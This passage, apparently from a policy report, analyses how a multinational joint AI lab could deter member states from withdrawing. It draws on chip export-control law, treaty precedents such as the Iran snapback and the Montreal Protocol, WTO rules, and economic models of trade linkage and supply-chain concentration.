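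Taiwan's powers have changed the most since the CSIS survey. CSIS found that no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip firms under end-user controls, but in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. That September it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan therefore has a legal way to restrict chip exports over a dispute unrelated to chips, although it suspended these restrictions within days.

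CSIS concludes that missing legal powers are only part of the reason allies have not matched American controls. Governments also need enough staff to enforce the rules and the willingness to do so. The lab's treaty could require members to pass the necessary laws before they join, but it would be harder to guarantee that members would be willing to use them against an ally.

### The MATCH Act

The United States is already trying to get its allies to tighten their controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their rules. According to Faisal, an earlier version would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but the negotiated version would allow it with American permission.

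The act is not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the final package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first public signal of support. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, but both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it.

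European governments object to the method more than to the controls themselves. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands in opposing the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

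A joint lab would partly meet this objection, because its members would agree to the controls when they joined. But the Dutch government also argues that deciding on its own exports is a matter of national sovereignty. An automatic penalty would require it to give up that decision years in advance, without knowing which state would be penalized.

### Why rented computing power escapes

Export law was written for things that cross borders, but when a company rents a chip, the chip stays in the data centre while the customer sends in data and instructions and gets results back. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that a customer can use on an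 American server but cannot download. A hosted AI model seems to fit that description.

The November 2026 rule works around the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. Significant means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the threshold for a large cluster in MIRI's draft.

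The rule also applies if a data centre changes how it uses its chips after buying them. To use it against a state that left the lab, BIS would have to add that state to the countries the rule covers. Foreign data centres with large customers there would then need licences. The rule gave data centres that already served such customers 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for operators with less need for more chips. Because the rule depends on exports and transfers abroad, it presumably does not apply to a data centre in the United States that bought its chips there.

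The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the 2018 statute so that the government could control foreigners' use of American-controlled items over a network, including through a cloud service. This would give BIS a much better basis for cutting off a leaver's rented computing power, and possibly its hosted models. But access counts as "remote access" only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That test would be difficult to apply to a bank in the leaver's capital that uses a model to answer customers.

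The House passed this bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it there. Senator Dave McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Faisal reports that language he supports on remote access is now in the AI Overwatch Act, so Congress could grant some of the new power through the defence bill even if the original bill goes no further.

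Other efforts are weaker, such as the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The November rule also formally removed the category that BIS had created in January 2025 to control AI model weights. Export law therefore provides the weakest basis for the losses that would hurt a departing state fastest. The president could restrict these services under emergency sanctions powers, but he would first have to declare that the state posed an unusual and extraordinary threat.

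### How the Iran snapback reversed the vote

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers had a device, known as snapback, for bringing back sanctions without a new vote to impose them. Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran and set out how they could return:

- Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. It did not have to prove its case first.
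- The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
- Unless that resolution passed, the old sanctions applied again after the thirtieth day.
- The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, as long as those contracts were consistent with the deal and the UN's resolutions.

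Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under the snapback, once a participant had given notice, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the power was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four of the 15 members voted in favour and nine were needed, so the resolution failed without anyone having to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

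The procedure worked as its drafters intended. It was automatic in that it needed no vote in New York, but national authorities still had to apply the sanctions, and not all of them did. Russia and China called the move legally void and refused to recognise it. The EU did reimpose its own sanctions, which required new decisions by its member governments on 29 September.

An earlier attempt shows why it matters who can start the process. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council proceeded as if the snapback had not been triggered. A joint lab could avoid this dispute by letting the withdrawal notice itself start the countdown.

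### The right to demand nuclear goods back

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets conditions for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. An agreement with a country that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state must normally give the United States a right to demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, along with any special nuclear material, such as plutonium, that the recipient produced with them. The right applies if the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks an agreement for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

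This can cover a lawful exit. The inspection agreements that most countries have under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last only as long as they belong to it, so a state that withdraws ends its inspections. In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Security Council encouraged all suppliers to demand a similar right but left the decision to each of them. The right would also apply if the agency found a recipient in breach of its inspection agreement. The Council also promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay.

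Even section 123 gives the United States only a right to ask for nuclear equipment and material back, not a duty, and it seems never to have used that right. A recipient that has just expelled inspectors may well refuse. A reactor is very hard to move, and spent fuel is not much easier because it is highly radioactive. Several agreements also require the United States to pay fair market value for whatever it takes back.

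AI chips would be much easier to ship home than a reactor, but also much easier to hide, so a right of return would probably work best for large data centres whose locations the members already knew. This right could be milder than Article XV of MIRI's draft, because a supplier would reclaim only what it had sold under the agreement. Paying for the returned chips would make the clause easier to accept, and might not cost very much because chips lose value quickly.

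### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol comes closer to treating withdrawal as the simple loss of a benefit. Under Article 4, as amended, parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. Finally, they had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and refrain from new subsidies or loans for such exports.

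Under Article 19, a party that has been under the main controls for four years can withdraw by giving a year's notice. It then becomes a non-party, like a state that never joined, and the trade bans apply to it without anyone having to find it at fault or vote on a penalty.

Article 4 also lets parties trade with a non-party state that has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the controls, if a meeting of the parties agrees that it does. A state can therefore stay out of the treaty and still keep its trade by protecting the ozone layer.

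Every UN member state has joined the protocol and none has withdrawn. The trade bans probably helped, but poorer countries also got money and extra time to adopt substitutes, which chemical companies found fairly quickly. National governments still had to write the bans into customs law, as they would for chips. They had less reason to resist than they would with chips, because the bans affected a small set of chemicals that everybody had agreed to phase out. AI chips are far more valuable, and the lab's members would want more of them.

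### Would world trade rules allow it?

Most states that might join a joint lab belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A rule that let lab members buy chips but barred a state that had left from buying them would seem to violate two articles of the WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires each WTO member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country, including in its export rules. Article XI generally forbids bans and quotas on exports, including those imposed through licences.

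China made these arguments against American chip controls in December 2022. The case has not yet gone before a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court. Jaffe thinks it is a surprisingly close call whether such controls violate Articles I and XI, and whether a security defence would succeed if they did. He finds that in nearly eighty years neither governments nor trade judges have ruled that export controls break these obligations, and that they have never properly explained why not. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export restrictions, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint by a large majority.

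The security defence in Article XXI allows a state to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the state takes it during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about how much of this a panel can review.

The United States argues that each state judges for itself what its security requires. On this reading, a lab member could end the case by declaring that cutting off the leaver was necessary for its security, even if the leaver had followed the withdrawal clause. But any government could use the same declaration to excuse ordinary protectionism, and the other obligations would then mean very little.

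WTO panels have taken the narrower view since a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. A panel decides for itself whether there is an emergency or one of the other listed situations. If there is, the state has wide freedom to choose its response, but it must act in good faith, and the response must be plausibly connected to its security. Russia won the 2019 case because its relations with Ukraine were clearly in an emergency. The United States lost cases in 2022 over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong, because the panels found no emergency serious enough.

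Penalizing a lawful exit would be hard to defend on this narrower reading. A state that leaves over money and has no plans for a dangerous model has not created an emergency. The members might argue that advanced AI chips are military supplies, and for some buyers that would be true. But the features that make the penalty credible also make it harder to justify as a security measure. The argument is weaker if the members sell the same chips to states that never joined, or if the penalty applies automatically, without anyone considering whether the departing state is a threat.

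The general law of countermeasures lets a state suspend some of its obligations towards another state that has wronged it. Leaving by the agreed procedure is not a wrong, so this law would not justify suspending obligations towards a state that does so. Rented computing power comes under a separate WTO agreement on services, which has its own security exception, so the same argument would arise there.

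Members could ask the WTO for a waiver. It granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders to keep rebel groups from selling them. In practice a waiver needs consensus, so if the members waited until a state had left, that state could block it. Members could also promise one another not to bring a trade case over the penalty. That promise might not bind a WTO panel, since the WTO's Appellate Body declined in 2015 to treat a trade agreement between Peru and Guatemala as giving up WTO rights.

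Losing a WTO case carries little practical risk for now. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the ruling without legal effect. The United States did this after its losses in 2022. A state that leaves the lab could still retaliate on its own, such as by withholding parts or minerals that the members need.

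### A possible clause

A joint lab could combine the reversed vote from the Iran deal with the Montreal Protocol's treatment of outsiders. In plain language, its withdrawal article might read:

1. A member may leave by giving the depositary 12 months' written notice. A member that refuses inspections for six months counts as having given notice.
2. Thirty days after the notice, the leaver loses its access to the chips, chipmaking equipment, computing power and supply contracts in the annex, unless the members vote to preserve it. Preserving it takes two-thirds of the votes, leaving out the leaver's own. If no member calls the vote, the depositary must.
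3. Before joining, each member passes a law requiring its export agency to refuse licences for annex items to any state the depositary lists as having given notice or left.
4. Shipments already on their way may arrive within 30 days. Safety repairs and hosted services for hospitals continue for a year.
5. States that never joined face the same limits. Any outsider, including a former member, can regain access by meeting the lab's safety standards and accepting inspections.

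Paragraph 5 makes the penalty easier to defend under trade rules, because the penalty then depends partly on safety and treats states that leave like other non-members. It also means that a state that does not want to build frontier models loses less by leaving. A lab that mainly wanted to keep its members might omit the paragraph and accept the greater legal risk.

The reversed vote in paragraph 2 would give a large member a lot of power. In Forethought's project, the United States could use its majority to ensure that a penalty on any other state went ahead, whereas under Forethought's own rules it would need other members' support to impose one. If the United States itself left, the other eight founders would hold just under a third of the remaining votes, slightly too few to keep the penalty in place on their own.

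The weakest point is paragraph 3. A member can pass the law before joining and repeal it later, and under U.S. domestic law a new statute overrides an older treaty. A government could also keep the law but interpret it leniently, or tell its export agency not to enforce it. If Washington kept licensing Nvidia's sales to a leaver, the other members could suspend its votes or take it to arbitration. They could also withhold lithography machines and memory, but that would start a second trade dispute, with the member they most depend on for chips.

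## What economic models predict about threats to cut off supply

A government that is thinking of leaving a joint AI lab has to weigh what it would gain against what it would probably lose. In the simplest model, it stays if

G < q × L

where G is the gain from leaving, L is the loss if the other members cut it off, and q is the probability that they impose the penalty and keep it in place.

Suppose a state would gain $30 billion by leaving, and a cut-off would cost it $50 billion. If it thinks the others are 80% likely to cut it off, its expected loss is $40 billion, so it stays. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to, its expected loss is $25 billion, so it leaves. Even at 80%, it would leave if it had built up enough domestic supply to reduce the loss to $35 billion, because its expected loss would then be $28 billion. To keep it in, the others would have to convince it that a cut-off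 was at least 86% likely.

This leaves out how long the penalty lasts. The harm from a chip ban grows over time, so suppose the loss of 50 arrives over five years as 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. If the penalty has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the expected loss is about 34 and the state stays, but at 80% the expected loss is about 22 and the state leaves. A penalty whose harm builds over years therefore has to be very likely to last if it is to deter withdrawal.

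The members are more likely to keep up a penalty if they lose little by it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models a halt in trade between each pair of 80 economies, or 3,160 cases. In the median case, one country lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. The United States lost less than its partner in all 79 of its cases. If it stopped trading with Canada or Mexico, it would lose about 1% of its economic activity or less, while that neighbour would lose about a tenth.

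These are short-run figures for a complete halt in trade, so they do not give L for chips alone. But they suggest that a small member should expect a higher q than a large one. The United States could bear the loss from punishing almost any other member, while the others would lose a great deal by punishing it.

### When linking adds enforcement power

The economist Giovanni Maggi distinguishes three kinds of issue linkage. Governments can negotiate two issues together, punish a breach of one agreement by suspending another, or use a threat in one area to get countries to take part in an agreement in another. A penalty for leaving a lab is mostly the third kind, but models of the second kind help explain when it would work.

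Linking two agreements can simply move enforcement power from one to the other. Suppose the lab's members also have a trade agreement. One member would gain 40 by breaking it and lose 60 when the others retaliated, so it keeps the agreement by a margin of 20. It would gain 25 by leaving the lab and lose only the lab's benefits, which it values at 10. Without a link, it keeps the trade agreement and leaves the lab. If the others would respond to either act by ending both agreements, it would gain 65 by breaking both and lose 70, so it keeps both. But the margin has shrunk from 20 to 5, so a smaller shock could now end both agreements at once.

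Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, studied this problem for tariffs and environmental taxes. In his model, two countries deal with each other repeatedly and keep their promises only if they fear retaliation. If the two policies do not affect each other, linking them strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. For instance, governments might get stricter environmental standards but have to accept higher tariffs.

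Linking two policies creates additional enforcement power if they are strategic complements, meaning that raising one increases the benefit of raising the other. A government that breaks both promises then gains less than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone, so the same punishment is a stronger deterrent. Limão finds that tariffs and environmental taxes are complements only if pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports do not have too much political influence.

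Something similar could happen with chips and a lab, depending on why a state wants to leave. A state that leaves to build a rival programme needs chips for it. Suppose its gain is 30 if it can still buy them and only 10 if it can't. At a q of 0.5, its expected gain is 20 and its expected loss is still 25, so it stays, whereas it would have left if its gain had been 30 either way. The threat therefore both adds a loss and reduces the gain. A state that leaves to save money keeps the savings with or without chips, so the link doesn't reduce its gain. The penalty should therefore deter potential rivals more than members who are tired of paying.

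Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* predicts that linking benefits strengthens the threat of losing them if they are substitutes, and weakens it if they are complements. (This does not contradict Limão, who uses "complements" to describe policies rather than benefits.) A state that could train good models of its own with imported chips could cope with losing either the chips or the lab's models, but losing both would hurt a great deal. A state that buys chips mainly to run the lab's models would have much less use for them after losing the models, so a chip ban would add little to the penalty.

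The members must also be able to keep the benefit from outsiders. According to *Issue linkage* (Currarini and Marchiori, 2022), linking independent issues is sure to make countries better off only if outsiders are almost completely excluded from the benefit on the easier issue. It is easier to exclude outsiders from AI chips than from data or algorithms, but a state that can smuggle chips or rent them abroad is only partly excluded.

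### Climate clubs and retaliation

The best-known model of a penalty for staying out of an agreement comes from climate policy. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each would prefer to leave the cuts to others. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that do not join.

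William Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of a climate club's carbon price and its tariff on non-members in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. With a carbon price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. At medium tariffs, raising the target price from $50 to $100 lowered the average carbon price, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a small club could not do them much harm.

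A joint lab could make the same mistake by asking too much of its members. Forethought's limits on training outside the project would be a much bigger sacrifice for a country with leading AI companies than for one without them. If several such countries stayed out, the remaining members would have fewer chips and machines to withhold.

Unlike a chip ban, Nordhaus's tariff penalty can benefit the countries that impose it. In one of his examples, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff. Of that $52.3 billion change, only $15.6 billion comes from escaping other countries' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from imposing tariffs on countries outside the club.

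Most of the incentive in this example is a reward for punishing others. A country can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices and bear part of the cost, but a member that bans chip exports gives up sales. Nordhaus notes that most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, so his results probably make a chip penalty look easier to sustain than it would be.

He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg drop this assumption in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019). In their model, identical countries trade and can each contribute to something that benefits them all, such as a stable climate. Contributors put tariffs on non-contributors, which respond with tariffs of their own.

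If a country saves more by not contributing than it gains from free trade with everybody else, the link has no effect and nobody contributes. If free trade is worth more, there are two stable outcomes. Either everybody joins or nobody does, and which one happens depends on what each country expects of the others. Joining pays only if the number of other members exceeds

(N − 1)/2 + F/(2T)

where F is what a country saves by not contributing and T is what it gains from free trade with one other country. The second term is positive, so a country always needs more than half of the others to join before it is better off joining too.

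For a lab with nine equal founders, each would need at least five of the other eight as partners. By the same calculation, if enough members left, those who remained would be in a trade war with more countries than they had as partners, and they would do better to leave too. Real members are far from equal, so which ones leave matters more than how many. The departure of the United States alone might be enough to make leaving the better choice for the rest.

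Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the model on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, a single player could link the two issues for the whole group. In another, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile, and those who voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds. When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried the link under each rule. Fifteen of the 19 coordinated very successfully when one player could decide, and almost all did when a vote was needed. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried the link under the single-player rule, but fewer than half made it work. Under the voting rule, three-quarters tried it and succeeded.

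Students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the result supports a common treaty provision. The lab's penalty could take effect only after a set number of members, including the main holder states, had ratified it. No state would then have to give up chip sales while the others were still deciding. Barrett and Dannenberg think the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which Barrett modelled in 1997, worked this way, with a minimum number of parties chosen so that the remaining countries would want to join.

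An export ban can also fail because members don't believe the group will carry it out. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with countries that stay out. Depending on how much the countries differed, the threat could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases it would have held the agreement together had it been credible, and payments between members could make it credible in some of these. A joint lab could set up a fund to pay the members whose companies lose the most sales, such as the Netherlands if ASML lost a large customer. The fund would raise q, and it would cost nothing in a year when nobody left.

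### Why states prepare before anyone cuts them off

A threat to cut off supply can change what countries do long before anyone carries it out. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this in three steps. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own companies. A dominant country then demands something from foreign companies, such as money, a political concession or less use of a rival's products, and threatens to cut off any company that refuses. Finally, the companies produce with whatever supplies they have.

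A company gives in if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is what its business is worth with access to the dominant country's supplies, T is the cost of the demands, and V₀ is what the business is worth without access, after it has found the best alternatives it can. Economists call this a participation constraint. The most the dominant country can demand is the gap between V and V₀, which is how Clayton and colleagues define its power.

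This is close to the stay-or-leave condition, with V − V₀ in place of L. There is no q because the dominant country always carries out its threats. Each company is so small that the dominant country loses nothing by cutting it off. A joint lab would be punishing an entire state, so its members would notice the loss.

In the model, the dominant country takes the whole gap, so foreign companies get only V₀. Their governments anticipate this and try to raise V₀ in advance. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems as their main example, because a payment system becomes more useful as more companies use it.

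Suppose a country's financial companies are worth 100 with access to the global payment system and 60 without it. If they join, the dominant country demands 40, leaving them with 60. If their government keeps them off the global system from the start, the domestic system gets more users and works better, so the companies are worth 65. The government prefers 65 to 60, so it keeps them off, and the dominant country gets nothing.

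In the basic model, every country prepares for threats by separating fully from the others. This leaves them all worse off than if nobody could make threats, because each must rely on its own small system. Clayton and colleagues call full separation an extreme result. In their general model, governments usually separate only partly, and if there are no economies of scale and prices do not respond, they do best to do nothing in advance. Economies of scale make early preparation worthwhile because a domestic industry with few customers now will be a poor substitute later. Chipmaking probably has economies of scale, because factories are extremely expensive and improve with experience.

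The dominant country can avoid this outcome by limiting its own demands. Suppose it promises to take no more than 20% of what the companies are worth with access. The companies keep 80, which is better than the 65 they could get alone, so their government lets them join. The dominant country gets 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a small enough share leaves both sides better off, and suggest that this helps explain why powerful countries set up bodies, such as the WTO, that restrict what those countries can do.

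However, they assume that the dominant country keeps this promise. Once other countries depend on its supplies, it would gain by breaking the promise and taking the full 40. A joint lab would have the same problem, and it would be worst with the United States, which could block any vote to penalise it.

### Why the last few suppliers matter so much

Power rises steeply as a country or group gets close to controlling the whole supply of something. Clayton and colleagues show this with a standard model in which buyers divide their spending among suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can switch. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others', buyers reduce their purchases from it by about σ% relative to their purchases from the others.

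The cost of a bundle of these products is

P = (Σ aᵢpᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where pᵢ is each supplier's price and aᵢ reflects how much buyers like its product. Each supplier's part of the sum is proportional to its share of spending. If suppliers with a combined share ω stop selling, the sum shrinks to 1 − ω of what it was, and the cost of the bundle is multiplied by

(1 − ω)^(−1/(σ−1))

With σ = 4, losing suppliers that hold 50% of the market multiplies the cost by 1.26. The multiplier rises to 1.88 if they hold 85% and 2.71 if they hold 95%. The table also includes the elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use for goods, which are fairly easy to replace, and for financial services, which are not.

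| Share of spending lost | Goods (σ = 6) | σ = 4 | Financial services (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.43 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 1.88 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 2.71 | 46.6 |

At σ = 4, a penalty that covers 95% of the supply raises the cost of the bundle by 171%. If holder states with 10 percentage points of that supply refuse to take part, the increase falls by about half, to 88%. The same refusal would matter much less if the penalty covered a smaller share to begin with. A drop in coverage from 60% to 50% reduces the increase from 36% to 26%.

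The full measure that Clayton and colleagues use gives smaller numbers, because it also takes into account how much a country spends on the product and how much it makes at home. With no domestic supply, the loss as a share of companies' profits is approximately

4 × (share of total spending) × ln(cost multiple)

The 4 comes from their assumption about how quickly returns diminish as a company grows. If AI chips were 1% of a country's spending and σ were 4, losing 95% of the supply would cut profits by about 4%. Losing 85% would cut them by 2.5%, and losing half would cut them by 0.9%. The curve keeps its shape, but in this model losing a product that is a small part of spending does only limited damage.

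Domestic production also reduces the harm from a cutoff. If the country already bought 30% of its chips at home, losing 95% of its imports would cost about 2.3% of profits instead of 4%. This assumes, as Clayton and colleagues do, that domestic and foreign products are harder to substitute for each other than products from different foreign countries. On these figures, a modest domestic industry would protect the country about as well as an independent foreign supplier with a tenth of the market.

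Clayton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about finance. They estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import. If their share fell from 90% to 80%, they would lose a great deal of power, but China would not gain as much, because a country with two possible suppliers does not have to give in to either. Countries could therefore protect themselves by finding other suppliers for a few critical inputs, and leave most of their trade unchanged.

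The allied group in these estimates includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so it covers most of the holder states for chips. But the estimates use trade data from 2019 and combine AI chips with all other goods and non-financial services. Nobody has put a reliable number on σ for AI compute. It probably depends on the use, since a company running an existing model can often use more of a weaker chip, while one training a frontier model may have no good alternative.

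The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the buyer as much as it wants at the old price. That is reasonable for a small country, since a supplier with 10% of the world market could serve all of it. The same supplier could not serve Germany or Japan without expanding, and a new chip factory takes years to build, so the formula would understate the penalty for them. The formula could also overstate the penalty, since it gives an infinite figure when the buyer loses every supplier, even though a state with data centres already full of chips could manage for quite a while.

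Lost profits may also be the wrong thing to measure. A government that left to build a rival might care mostly about falling behind in a military or technological race, while one that left for financial reasons might care little about losing the newest chips. The models can predict whether the penalty gets stronger or weaker when suppliers join or drop out, but they give no usable estimate of L for any actual country.

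### Would a narrow trigger reassure the members?

Clayton and colleagues model a country that can threaten others over anything. A joint lab's penalty, by contrast, would apply only to withdrawal, and every member would know this before joining. That could reduce members' incentive to protect themselves, for the same reason that a promise to limit demands does.

In the earlier example, domestic supply would reduce the state's loss in any cut-off from 50 to 35, a saving of 15. If the state sees a 20% chance that a holder state will cut it off over some unrelated quarrel, domestic supply is worth 0.2 × 15 = 3 as protection against that. Suppose the state also sees a separate 20% chance that a future government will insist on leaving the lab regardless of the penalty. If the others are then 80% likely to impose the penalty, domestic supply is worth another 0.2 × 0.8 × 15 = 2.4.

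If the treaty allowed cut-offs only for withdrawal, and the state believed it, the value of domestic supply would fall from 5.4 to 2.4. An industry that cost 4 to build would no longer be worth building as insurance. The insurance would be worth nothing to a state that was certain it would never leave. On this view, a threat limited to withdrawal is much less likely than a general threat to push members towards making their own chips.

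But a state may want domestic supply even if it has no intention of leaving. In the first example, the state would gain 30 by leaving and expects to lose 40, so the other members could raise its contribution, or relax a safety rule it cares about, until it was almost 10 worse off, and it would still stay. With domestic supply, its expected loss is only 28, so the others would have to offer it something worth at least 2 to keep it. Domestic supply has improved its bargaining position by 12, far more than it was worth as insurance. A narrow trigger doesn't prevent this, because the penalty affects every negotiation inside the lab even if nobody mentions it.

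A member might also doubt that the trigger would stay narrow. In a later dispute unrelated to the lab, holder states could use the same laws and officials that make the penalty automatic. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a government starts to resist foreign pressure once it recognises its source. Because this is an assumption of the model, it is not evidence that governments behave this way. If they do, publishing the penalty in a treaty would let members start resisting on the day they signed.

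The treaty could reduce these worries by limiting what members can demand of one another and when they can impose the penalty. It could cap each state's contribution, require unanimity to change the main safety rules, and guarantee chip supplies to members in good standing. These promises would do for the lab what the 20% limit does in the payments example, as long as the holder states kept them. They would also give a state fewer reasons to leave.

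Even so, some members would probably hedge. A country as small as Luxembourg could hardly build a chip industry whatever the treaty said, so a narrow trigger may be the only reassurance available to it. Germany, Japan and South Korea already have large parts of the supply chain and could add to them at a lower cost. The penalty also depends on their cooperation. If one of them built a complete supply chain to protect itself, it would become an alternative supplier for the next state that wanted to leave.

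## Who controls the inputs and how quickly their loss would be felt

A state that is thinking of leaving would want to know who else could sell it whatever the members withheld. Some inputs have a dozen other sellers, and at least one has none. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

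where sᵢ is each supplier's share as a fraction of the market. A single supplier gives 10,000, and four equal ones give 2,500. Because of the squaring, large suppliers count for far more than small ones. A firm with 90% of a market adds 8,100 to the index, and one with 10% adds only 100. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers of AI's supply chain on this scale, using figures available in July 2026. The layers nearest the user are the least concentrated, with use of frontier models scoring about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. Chip design software scores 2,030 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. EUV lithography scores 10,000 because only ASML makes the machines. Gallium,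 a metal found in some chips and power electronics, scores 9,804 because China produces 99% of it.

Most of these figures count companies, but governments would impose the penalty, and a government can give the same order to every company it regulates. Akimitsu scores the developers of frontier models at only about 500 when he counts organisations, but at more than 5,000 when he counts countries, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

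The same is true of cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of the market, and counted as a single American supplier, they alone would add almost 4,000 to the index. In memory, SK Hynix has about 57%, which implies that Samsung and Micron have around 21.5% each. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so South Korea has about 78% and the index by country is roughly 6,600.

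### Losing an input or paying more for it

Akimitsu argues that the danger in the most concentrated layers is losing an input altogether, and that a higher price would do little harm. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price adds about θ% to that cost. Suppose gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If its price tripled, the chip would cost 0.2% more, which hardly anyone would notice. But a factory without gallium could not make the chip at all.

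This applies much better to minerals and small components than to finished AI chips. Hardware is the largest part of the full cost of running AI models. If chips were half the cost of a data centre and their price doubled, the data centre would cost 50% more. A state that left but could still buy chips through middlemen at twice the price would suffer, but it could carry on. Members that wanted a milder penalty could put a surcharge on AI chips sold to former members, whereas a surcharge on gallium would have almost no effect.

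The index also does not measure how long a buyer would need to find or build a replacement. Gallium and EUV lithography have nearly the same score, but gallium would be far easier to replace. It is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to existing plants. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world currently produces.

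Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, so a government would probably have to subsidise a new producer. That would still be much easier than building a second ASML. ASML took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a machine that factories could rely on, with help from specialised suppliers in several countries.

### Which states hold the chokepoints

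The table matches the main inputs to the countries with legal authority over them. The concentration figures are Akimitsu's.

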